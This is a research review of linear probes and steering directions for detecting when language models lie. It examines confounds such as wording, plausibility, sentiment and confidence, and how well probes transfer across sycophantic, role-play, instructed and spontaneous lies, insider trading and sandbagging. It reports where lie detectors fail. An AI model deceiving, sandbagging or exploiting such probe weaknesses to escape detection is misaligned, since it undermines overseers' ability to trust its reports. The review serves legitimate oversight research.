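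The wording of a response can also confound probes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a response denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

The researchers built persona directions by comparing deceptive roles with honest ones. At layer 20, the direction from an existing set of roles scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.148). Adding roles that pretend not to know something improved the ranking, but mostly because the new direction responded to the wording of denials, whether or not they were true.

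To remove the effect of wording, they kept only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest responses. They then compared the persona directions with 1,000 random directions on the same responses. In Llama and Qwen, all three main persona directions fell within the range that covered 95 percent of the random ones. In Gemma, the three directions reached only the edge of that range, and in Mistral, one was clearly above it.

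A different direction did somewhat better. The researchers put the same denials after 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference of means. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. But the two sets of questions still differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

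### Correctness, self-judgement and plausibility

The persona data also can't separate the assistant's default beliefs from the truth. The researchers dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the two match in every remaining case.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model says it is correct when asked afterwards. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered maths questions and questions about film actors. Lu looked at correct answers that the models rejected and wrong answers that they endorsed.

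Lu computed an ordinary correctness direction, the difference of means between correct and wrong answers, in one subject and used it to score the conflicts in the other. The endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

Lu also estimated a separate direction for each property from the average activations of the four possible combinations. For self-judgement, the formula is

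v = ½ × [(correct and endorsed − correct and rejected) + (wrong and endorsed − wrong and rejected)]

Correctness is the same on both sides of each subtraction, so it cancels out. Swapping self-judgement and correctness in this procedure gives the correctness direction. In the other subject, the self-judgement directions predicted the model's judgement of the conflicting answers with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness directions predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than chance. The gap remained after Lu removed the effects of an answer's probability and length.

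This confound may be partly useful for measuring honesty. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so a direction that tracks the model's own judgement is closer to measuring honesty than one that tracks the facts. But the judgement might depend on how familiar or fluent an answer seems. The conflicts also came only from confident judgements, on questions where the model gave both correct and wrong answers.

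Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether truth probes respond to a persona's beliefs. They wrote statements that are false today but that a historical figure would have accepted. For Darwin, one such statement was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They matched these with false statements that the same person would have rejected, and scored both sets on their calibrated scale from false (0) to true (1).

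Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play these figures raised the truth probe's scores for the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.124. Emergent misalignment raised the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Ordinary role-play therefore seems to change what a model says much more than it changes a truth probe's scores.

However, every method of creating a persona raised the scores of falsehoods the persona would accept, relative to the matched falsehoods. This could mean that the model partly adopts the persona's beliefs, or that the probe responds to how probable a statement is in context.

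The calibrated scores give some evidence that the probes respond to plausibility. The accepted falsehoods, which are outdated but respectable claims, averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning on the persona. This implies about 0.38 in the original model, where they were already more than a third of the way from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

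### Finding a confound and removing it

Before extracting a direction, a researcher can look for confounds by trying to predict the honesty labels without activations. Predictors to try include the response's length, its probability, whether it follows the instructions, and the output of a simple text classifier. Any property that predicts the labels well is a possible confound. In the persona data with the original prompts, for example, the honest answer had the higher probability in 83 percent of pairs.

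The next step is to count the cases where the candidate and honesty disagree. If they agree in 95 percent of responses, a study needs 500 responses to expect 25 disagreements, and at 99 percent it needs 2,500. If they always agree, more of the same data can't help, and the researcher has to write cases where they disagree, such as true answers in the wrong format.

The researcher then scores the conflicting cases with the direction, without retraining it. An AUROC near 1 for honesty is evidence that the direction tracks honesty rather than this confound, and one near 0 is evidence that it tracks the confound. A value near 0.5 could mean that it tracks a mixture of the two or neither. Scoring random directions on the same cases shows how far an AUROC can differ from 0.5 by chance.

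The conflicts also help compare methods. If a probe and a contrastive-prompt direction give similar scores on ordinary responses but not on the conflicts, the confound may explain much of their agreement. If both score near 0 on the conflicts, they track the same wrong property.

The researcher can remove the confound by adding examples in which it conflicts with honesty, until all four combinations of the two are equally common in the training data. If honesty and the confound have separate, additive effects on the activations, the confound then cancels out of the difference of means, as the prescribed answer did once the training data included the rival conversations. Each further confound doubles the number of combinations. With three confounds there are 16, so 25 examples of each would require 400 responses.

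Balancing every property quickly becomes impractical, and researchers may have to control only the most obvious ones. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), for example, controlled for length and number of messages in 163,016 transcripts.

The final test should use a conflict that the training data don't contain. A researcher who has balanced the training data for likelihood and compliance could test the new direction on personas, as in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. If the direction fails and the researcher adds personas to the training data, the next version will need a different independent test.

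## Whether honesty separates from sentiment, confidence and general good conduct

Confidence, pleasantness and general good conduct are harder to rule out than obedience or likelihood, because they may be related to honesty. For example, a model can often sound sure when it reports what it believes, and may hedge when it invents an answer. We should therefore measure these three traits alongside honesty as rivals to it, without expecting the correlations to be zero.

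Suppose readers rate how confident a set of responses sounds, and their ratings correlate 0.3 with whether the responses are honest. If scores on an honesty direction and a confidence direction also correlate about 0.3 on those responses, the directions overlap about as much as the traits do. If the scores correlate 0.7, and noise in the ratings doesn't explain the difference, at least one direction probably also measures the other trait.

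The expected correlation between honesty and confidence depends on the mix of responses in the test set. It can be negative if the set contains many honest "I don't know" answers and many confident bluffs.

### Confidence and a probe's advantage

Probes are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers, which can suggest that the model knows the truth but says something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared each model's more probable answer with the output of a logistic regression probe trained on correct and incorrect answers.

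For GPT-J, the probe raised accuracy from 61.8 to 62.5 percent on general yes-or-no questions, from 84.1 to 88.6 percent on science questions, and from 50.4 to 71.0 percent on true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The probe was also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigned were closer to how often it was right.

A probe can outperform the model's own answers through better calibration alone, without any hidden knowledge in the model. For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", and the probe gives 0.55 to the right one. The probe counts as correct and the model as incorrect, but 0.55 is little evidence that the model knew the answer.

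Liu and colleagues don't say what percentage of the probe's advantage comes from calibration. Confident contradictions, where the probe gave high probability to the right answer and the model gave high probability to the wrong one, were rare on the first two datasets. They were more common on the crowdworkers' claims, but the probe also made more errors there. The models' answers were close to chance on those claims, and the researchers suspect that a better prompt would have helped. Overall, most disagreements came from uncertainty or from the probe and the model doing well on different questions.

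The comparison also favoured the probes, which had many training examples while the models had none. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on science and 4.0 on the claims, but fell 1.7 points short on the general questions. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may no longer hold. Even so, a disagreement between a probe and an answer isn't enough to identify a lie.

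### Statements the model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested what probes do when the model has no basis for an answer. They used true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled the last group "neither", because a model can't have learned whether those statements are true. The study covered cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

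The researchers added a way to abstain to three kinds of two-class probe, including the difference of means. They used conformal prediction, which relies on held-out examples to decide which labels are plausible for each statement. If both "true" and "false" were plausible, or neither was, they counted the result as "neither". The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false.

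This makes sense geometrically. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about unknown things at (1, 5). The second coordinate represents unfamiliarity, but a probe trained only on familiar statements doesn't use it, so it gives the unknown statements the same score as the true ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three detectors, each separating one class from the other two, and combined their outputs into probabilities for the three classes. This worked considerably better than the two-class probes. A simpler three-class probe did about as well on the last token alone, so much of the improvement seems to come from including the third class. The simpler probe did worse on whole sentences.

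The directions for "true" and "false" also weren't exact opposites. Exact opposites would span one effective dimension, and perpendicular directions would span two. The new method's directions spanned 1.93 on average, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood.

This matters for honesty because a model can't contradict a default belief it doesn't have. If it guesses where Staakess is, the answer may be overconfident, but it isn't a lie by the definition in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. A two-class probe could still flag the guess as a lie. However, the new detector may partly respond to strange spellings rather than missing knowledge, because all the "neither" statements contain made-up names. Testing it on real but obscure cities would be useful.

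### Truth and pleasantness

There is little direct evidence on whether honesty separates from sentiment. No published study appears to test an honesty direction on true and false statements that are equally often pleasant and unpleasant. The closest study, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025), argues that models judge what is good and what is true along a shared axis.

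They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and took the first principal component of the activations just before it answered. They extracted a second component while the model classified words as positive or negative, and a third while it judged claims about alphabetical order "right" or "wrong". They then compared the first component, which they call the judgment axis, with each of the others:

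| Comparison with the judgment axis | Correlation between scores | Similarity between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative words | 0.964 | 0.556 |
| True or false alphabetical claims | 0.995 | 0.640 |

The scores agree much better than the directions do, probably in part because the model makes a two-way choice in each task. Any directions that separate the two groups will give correlated scores, as with a shared honesty label.

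The table also does not show how similar the sentiment and truth directions are to each other. Two directions with similarities of 0.556 and 0.640 to a third could have any similarity to each other from about −0.28 to 0.99.

Another problem is that the shared axis might represent whether the next word is pleasant, like "right" or "positive", or unpleasant, like "wrong" or "negative". The researchers recorded activations just before the answer. Steering along the axis shifted choices between pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between neutral words like "apple" and "banana", which fits this explanation as well as theirs. Their value task avoided pleasant and unpleasant answer words by using the letters A and B, but the prompt defined A as support.

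Steering also changed factual reasoning. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, it sometimes justified the answer with a false claim, such as that "i" comes before "h". This is good evidence that a direction found with value judgments can affect factual ones. But the element common to both kinds of judgment may be agreement rather than pleasantness. In Gemma 2 9B, the truth component predicted the model's own answers perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but the actual truth much less well (0.706).

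A better test would make honesty and pleasantness vary independently. Imagine that a prompt contains a patient's biopsy report and the model tells the patient the result:

| Report | What the model says | Honest? | Pleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | "The tumour is benign." | yes | yes |
| Benign | "The tumour is malignant." | no | no |
| Malignant | "The tumour is benign." | no | yes |
| Malignant | "The tumour is malignant." | yes | no |

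Each sentence is honest in one row and dishonest in another, so its wording alone can't show whether it is a lie. A direction that measures only positive sentiment would have an AUROC for honesty of 1 when the report is benign, 0 when it is malignant and 0.5 overall. An honesty direction would score near 1 in both cases. Researchers should give separate scores for benign and malignant reports, because a dataset with mostly benign reports could make a sentiment direction look like a good lie detector.

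The test should also include pleasant sentences that contain a negation, such as "The tumour is not malignant". Negated statements caused errors in Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had found that models represent negation along a separate direction.

Researchers could also measure the geometric overlap between sentiment and honesty directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) computes a sentiment direction as the difference of means between positive and negative texts, then calculates what fraction of its squared length lies in the space spanned by a set of emotion directions. The same calculation would work with several honesty directions in place of the emotion directions.

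### Is honesty just good behaviour?

An assistant model's training rewards honesty together with helpfulness, harmlessness and acceptance of human correction, so an honesty direction might represent good behaviour in general. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits in each of four models. For each trait, they wrote five instructions encouraging it and five discouraging it, combined each instruction with 30 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token before the model's answer.

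The desirable traits were honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility, which means accepting human correction. The others were sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. These are the average cosines:

| Model | Among the four desirable traits | Among the other three | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.294 | −0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.384 | 0.207 | −0.336 |
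| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.007 | −0.202 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.381 | 0.367 | −0.454 |

Apart from the 0.007 in Qwen, these averages are much further from zero than they would be for random directions, but a cosine of 0.37 still means an angle of 68 degrees. When the researchers had another model paraphrase all the instructions, the old and new directions for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.88. The seven directions are therefore more than versions of a single good-or-bad direction. But the averages don't show how close honesty is to any particular trait.

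We can check how much of the pattern a single good-or-bad axis would explain. Suppose every desirable direction has a cosine of a with this axis, every undesirable one has a cosine of −b, and the directions share no other component. The average cosine would then be a² among desirable directions, b² among undesirable ones and −ab between the two groups. In Llama, a² = 0.371 and b² = 0.294, which gives a predicted between-group average of −0.33, close to the actual −0.38. In Qwen, the prediction is −0.04 and the actual value is −0.20, so a single axis isn't enough to explain the pattern.

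Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers constructed the directions. One of the instructions against power-seeking is to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". Subtracting the average activation for such instructions therefore gives the power-seeking direction a negative corrigibility component, regardless of how the model itself represents these traits. One language model also drafted the instructions for all seven traits, and it may have written all the undesirable ones in a similar villainous style. The researchers also recorded activations before the model answered, so the directions may represent how the model processes such instructions more than how it behaves.

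The negative cosines with confidence may also depend on the wording of the instruction. Telling a model to sound certain about everything means telling it to overclaim, which is a form of dishonesty. A confidence direction built from questions the model can and can't answer might be positively related to honesty instead.

Some evidence also suggests that the model matters. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* used one recipe to find directions for 16 psychological scales, such as empathy and loneliness, in 14 models. It compared the cosines between the directions with the correlations between the same scales in 272 students. The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 14B but only 0.13 in the version without instruction tuning. If the recipe alone determined the pattern of cosines, both versions should have shown the same pattern. Controlling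 for similar wording in the questionnaires hardly changed the average result across models.

Directions for different traits could also overlap because the traits are associated in the training text. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe their personality directions as approximately perpendicular but found a positive cosine between "nervous" and "careless". They suggest the model learned this from texts in which anxious people pay less attention. An overlap between honesty and kindness might have a similar origin.

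The honesty direction also detects other kinds of bad behaviour well, which is more worrying. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on several datasets, including risky financial advice, and used the seven trait scores to train a detector that predicts how often each model would give misaligned answers. The detector missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions of the models when it used all seven scores, and 2.8 percent when it used only the honesty score. The honesty direction may respond to bad conduct in general, or the training may also have made the models dishonest, since some of the data contained misinformation.

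To tell honesty apart from kindness, a researcher could write one instruction that asks for brutal truths meant to hurt the user and another that asks for comforting lies. If an existing honesty direction scores the comforting lies higher than the brutal truths, it is mostly measuring kindness.

### When steering one trait moves another

Steering can test whether changing one trait also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in three models for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness and telling the user about uncertainty. They extracted directions by difference of means, steered with each direction that reliably changed its target behaviour, and had a judge model score every response for all 67 behaviours.

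Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The scores depend heavily on the judge. When one of the researchers rated examples without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

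If steering towards one trait also changes another, that doesn't show that their directions measure the same trait. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. It explained at most 19 percent of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23 percent.

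Steering may also create links between traits that are absent in ordinary responses. A single pattern, roughly whether answers were elaborate or brief, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in steering effects. In unsteered responses, the leading pattern accounted for 10 percent or less. If steering for honesty makes a model more helpful, that might be because it writes longer answers.

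Other side effects contradict what the traits' names suggest. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering models towards commonsense morality increased bias. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for critical roles reduced sycophancy, though they weren't extracted for that purpose.

But related behaviours can sometimes be steered separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right. In Qwen3-30B, steering against or towards agreement with wrong users changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but changed other behaviours by only about 1 point. The study found this separation only in some layers. This matters for honesty because steering against sycophancy with a direction that doesn't separate the two kinds of agreement could also stop the model from agreeing with true statements.

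### Removing a rival trait

Researchers can try to remove a rival trait from the data, the direction or the correlation. Each approach can also remove some honesty.

Matched pairs can remove the correlation between honesty and confidence from the data. Suppose 80 of 100 honest responses are confident, compared with 30 of 100 dishonest ones. Matching on confidence leaves 30 confident and 20 hesitant responses in each group, so confidence no longer predicts the label. But matching also discards 50 of the 70 hesitant dishonest responses. If most of the model's lies are hesitant, the resulting direction may work best on an unusual kind of lie.

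Projection removes the rival from the direction. For an honesty direction v and a rival direction s of length 1, the new direction is

v′ = v − (v·s)s

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and s is (1, 0), this gives (0, 0.8). The new direction is perpendicular to the rival, but its scores can still correlate with the rival's scores. For example, if both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the scores on (0, 0.8) and (1, 0) correlate 0.5. To make them uncorrelated on a dataset with covariance Σ, we have to subtract a different amount:

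v′ = v − (vᵀΣs / sᵀΣs)s

In the example, this gives (−0.4, 0.8). A different dataset may require a different correction.

Removing one direction also may not remove the trait. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) projected a direction for pleasantness out of Qwen3-4B's activations and retrained a sentiment probe on what remained. The new probe's AUROC was 0.907, down only from 0.909. Choosing the direction is also difficult, because *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that the direction varied with the layer and the stories used to extract it. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim showing that making steering directions perpendicular doesn't stop them interfering with each other.

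Projection can also remove too much. If the rival direction comes from instructions to be "good" or "bad", it probably contains some honesty, because lying is part of behaving badly. Projecting it out would remove that part of honesty along with kindness and obedience.

Partial correlation leaves the directions alone and adjusts the correlation between two honesty scores, x and y, for a rival score z:

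adjusted correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If two honesty scores correlate 0.5 with each other and each correlates 0.6 with a confidence score, their correlation after adjusting for confidence is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, which suggests some agreement beyond confidence. But if the confidence score has a reliability of only 0.7, its noise makes the adjustment too small. Correcting for that noise reduces the adjusted correlation to about −0.03, so confidence could explain all of the agreement.

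Adjusting for confidence can also understate how closely two methods agree. Suppose both methods measure honesty, and lying makes the model less confident. If the two honesty scores and the confidence score each correlate 0.7 with honesty and are otherwise unrelated, each pair of scores correlates 0.49. Adjusting for confidence lowers the correlation between the two honesty scores to 0.33, even though they correlate only because both measure honesty.

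## Whether different kinds of dishonesty share a direction

Two methods can also disagree because their training data contain different kinds of lie. Suppose a contrastive-prompt direction comes from lies the model was instructed to tell, and a probe comes from answers that flatter the user. In the first invented matrix, where scores mostly reflect the trait, honesty scores from two methods correlate at 0.49. If these two kinds of lying correlate at only 0.5, that figure drops to 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.25, the same as in the second invented matrix, where scores mostly reflect the method. We therefore can't tell from a low correlation whether the methods are poor or the lies are different.

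### Five kinds of truth, sycophancy and role-play

For their probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues used true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from "A implies B" and "B implies C"
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to give a jury correct information

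They also collected sycophantic lies. The model first answered multiple-choice questions on science and maths without context. It then got the same questions from an invented expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who named an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, the researchers labelled the new answer a lie. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question, given when the same expert had named the model's original answer. The model behaved sycophantically in only 8.5 percent of cases.

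In another dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on most existing deception tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies and the role-play data. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset.

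The role-play result is weak evidence of a separate kind of dishonesty, because the role-play dataset's labels are the reverse of the facts. A probe that tracked the facts perfectly would score 0 on it. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, and would score about 0.72 with its sign reversed.

The failure on sycophancy may arise partly because the model isn't always lying when it agrees with a professor. If its belief has changed, it will represent both its new answer and the matched honest one as true, and a truth probe should score about 0.5. The model did switch more often when it was less confident, but Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions where it had been fairly confident, or only those it had answered correctly. This makes uncertainty alone a less likely explanation, though a confident model can still defer to an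 expert.

### What joint training can show

The joint probe may succeed because all these lies share a direction that no single dataset reveals, or because it adds up unrelated directions.

Suppose activations have one coordinate for lying in general and another for each kind of lie, all with independent noise of variance 1. If the kinds share a component, a factual lie shifts an activation by (1, 2, 0) and a sycophantic lie by (1, 0, 2). If they share nothing, the shifts are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). With unlimited data and normally distributed noise, the difference of means gives these AUROCs:

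| Training data | Test data | Shared component | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | Factual lies | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Factual lies | Sycophantic lies | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Both kinds | Either kind | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Both kinds | A third kind | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Five kinds | A sixth kind | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Joint training works nearly as well when the two kinds of lie share no component, because the direction (0, 1, 1) detects both. The two cases differ more clearly on a kind of lie that was absent from training. If there is a shared component, training on more kinds of lie should improve detection of new kinds, because the specific components average out.

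### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues tried to isolate the directions that different datasets share. They trained a probe on all the data, projected its direction out of every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had five general directions. The first was 85 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the dataset, and the later ones also worked well across datasets. After removing all five, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, then trained a separate probe on each dataset. The resulting directions were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

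These results support what the researchers call a truthfulness spectrum, with directions that range from general to specific. They also erased whatever predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Some of the new probes transferred to certain kinds of truth but failed on others, which suggests that some directions fall between general and specific.

But repeated removal can overstate the number of separate properties. In the earlier example with honesty and response length, honesty shifts activations by (3, 0), but the best detector is (5, −4). Removing the detector's direction leaves a shift of about (1.2, 1.5), which still separates honest from dishonest responses with an AUROC of about 0.67. The procedure would find a second honesty direction even though honesty moves activations along only one.

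The specific directions are also hard to interpret. The procedure removes everything that transfers, so the remainder is unlikely to transfer, whether it represents a special kind of truth or a quirk of the dataset. A language model generated most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced such quirks.

They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. General directions lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7 percent.

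These effects are tiny, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions found with factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which also contains some sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general directions could be useful for detecting lies but not for steering.

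The separation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods also depends on training. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before they were trained as chat assistants, probes for four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar separation, but only with a stronger penalty on the probes' weights. Two honesty directions that agree in a base model could therefore disagree in its chat version.

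### One detector or several

If lies differ this much, specialized detectors might work better than one general detector. Natarajan and colleagues, who found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in probe performance, tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe for each.

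| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of specialization, because the researchers picked each specialized probe after seeing its results on the test data. But chance can't explain the whole gain. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes in 8 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

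Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also correlated with one another, at 0.85 on average. Another six, including bluffing and overt lies, formed a looser group with an average correlation of 0.53. The 16 names therefore don't correspond to 16 separate traits. But all the probes used the same factual statements and algorithm, so some of the agreement may come from the method.

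Moustafa and colleagues found that no type of lie was consistently best for training probes. They trained probes with extra examples of fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, or a mixture of the three, and also with no extra examples, reading activations at two layers. At the shallower layer, exaggerations worked best for detecting a false claim to be human, while omissions worked best for detecting false denials of hazardous knowledge. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for detecting the claim to be human. The mixture never worked best. They ran no significance tests, so some of these differences may be noise.

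### Lies on instruction and lies with a motive

Most contrastive prompts include an instruction to lie, but people who want a lie detector are usually more worried about lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lie in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts also contained an instruction to deceive, while others described a situation that gave the model a reason to deceive. A judge model labeled which of the uninstructed responses were deceptive.

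At layer 35, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Both are far above the 0.011 expected by chance, but the directions are 59 and 64 degrees apart. Noise could account for part of the gap. Differences between the two sets of prompts could too, since the cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction separating the sets.

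Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception less well, with a best AUROC of 0.918. Probes that classified the type of deception transferred much less evenly. After training on instructed examples, they classified honest responses almost perfectly but recognized only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

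Steering showed the reverse asymmetry. On the spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the judge's fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to only 46. Luikham suggests that an explicit instruction produces a stronger signal, which steers more effectively, while subtler examples make a probe rely on features that transfer better.

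The evidence comes from one model, and both sets of prompts followed a similar design, which may have helped the directions match. It still suggests that instructed lies can reveal part of what spontaneous lies have in common. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes transfer broadly among prompted lies. A probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0, and probes transferred between different ways of eliciting lies with an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family. However, these tests changed the language or template, which is a smaller change than a different motive for lying.

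### When probes fail on another dataset

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B on its deception datasets, which include role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). One researcher later posted a small follow-up online, using these three datasets and five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC of about 0.9, but the average fell to 0.468 across 30 tests on a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on role-play usually scored honest responses in the sandbagging dataset as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

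This doesn't refute the original result, which came from a much larger model and from probes trained on instructions. The small models also only processed responses written by the 70B model, so they may have had no intention to deceive that a probe could detect. The sandbagging responses were multiple-choice answers in a fixed format, unlike the free-form role-play. In a later test on a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging only the last four tokens in both training and testing raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221 to 0.577.

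Another experiment on one of the same models also suggests that the reversal depends on the setup. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the follow-up. They used the same two datasets as the follow-up but read a deeper layer and scaled the activations differently.

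They then tried to improve transfer by training probes on small subsets of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. To find out how well this could work, they added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights were still learned only from role-play data. In a second version, a language model chose the components without seeing any target data. For each component, it read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it and rated how likely the difference between them was to carry over to other settings.

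| Test data | All coordinates | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The language model's choice closed 78 percent of the gap for insider trading and 25 percent for sandbagging. Role-play data therefore contain information about other kinds of deception that an ordinary probe doesn't use well. The ordinary probe's highest-weighted components transferred no better than the full set of coordinates, which suggests that these components mostly reflect features of the role-play data.

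But this doesn't establish a single general direction. The search with target labels selected 8 to 15 components for each dataset, and only five components appeared in more than one selection. If one direction worked for all the datasets, we might expect the selections to overlap more.

### Misleading without saying anything false

A model can also deceive people without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 97 questions. Each question had an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For example, one question was what industry the chipmaker Broadcom operates in, and the misleading answer was that it originally manufactured LEDs.

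When Berger asked the models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples, Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it 22 times, which is below chance. The result shows that some small models can recognize a misleading answer, but it doesn't show that they would use one unprompted, because they were following instructions and choosing from a list.

Berger then trained truth probes on true and false statements, either alone or as replies to a question, and applied them to all three kinds of answer in the same format. These are the percentages that the probes flagged as false:

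| Model | Format | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statement alone | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama | Reply to a question | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Mistral | Statement alone | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral | Reply to a question | 65 | 83 | 19 |
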